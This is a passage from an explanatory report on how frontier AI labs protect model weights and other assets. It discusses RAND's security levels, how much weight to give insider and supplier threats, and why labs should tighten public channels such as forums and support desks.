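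The highest levels impose much greater burdens. RAND's experts agreed closely on the first two levels but disagreed about the fourth and fifth, especially about measures that would slow down research. Some thought the number of people with access to weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. At level 3, RAND itself sets looser limits, allowing 100 people to run code near the weights with limited output, 50 to use them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies.

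Labs can set different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its research at level 2. Likewise, a support desk doesn't need the strictest security, as long as someone who takes it over can't get much further into the company's systems.

### Are insiders and suppliers the bigger threat?

A sceptic could argue that labs should spend this money elsewhere. A spy on the staff doesn't need to write a believable support request, and a corrupted software tool can reach thousands of companies at once. The experts consulted for both RAND frameworks take these threats very seriously. The 2024 group agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and the 2026 group repeatedly put the recruitment and manipulation of people first.

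The public record also supports the sceptic about weights. None of the attacks through public channels described in earlier sections is known to have reached a frontier lab's weights, and there is no known case of a support ticket leading to the theft of a frontier model. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because several national security experts told RAND that most of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

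However, defenses against insiders and outsiders overlap. Hacktron's researchers were outsiders, but once they controlled an employee's account, OpenAI's systems treated them as insiders. RAND says its level 3 measures reduce the danger from both dishonest employees and attackers who can pose as employees. Limits on who can use the weights, approval by two people and slow connections out of the server work against both groups.

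A lab's public channels may also depend on suppliers. Its forum may run on another company's software, and its support agents may work for a contractor. Someone who wants to bribe an insider may find one of those agents easier to approach than a senior researcher.

If a lab cares only about its weights and can take only a few measures, it should start with the controls closest to the weights, because those work whatever route the attacker takes. But public channels also give attackers a route to code, research, private conversations and the model's behaviour, and limiting how fast weights can leave a server protects none of these. Narrowing a forum token's permissions or deleting old tickets is easy by comparison, so a lab has no good reason to put it off until it can stop spies.
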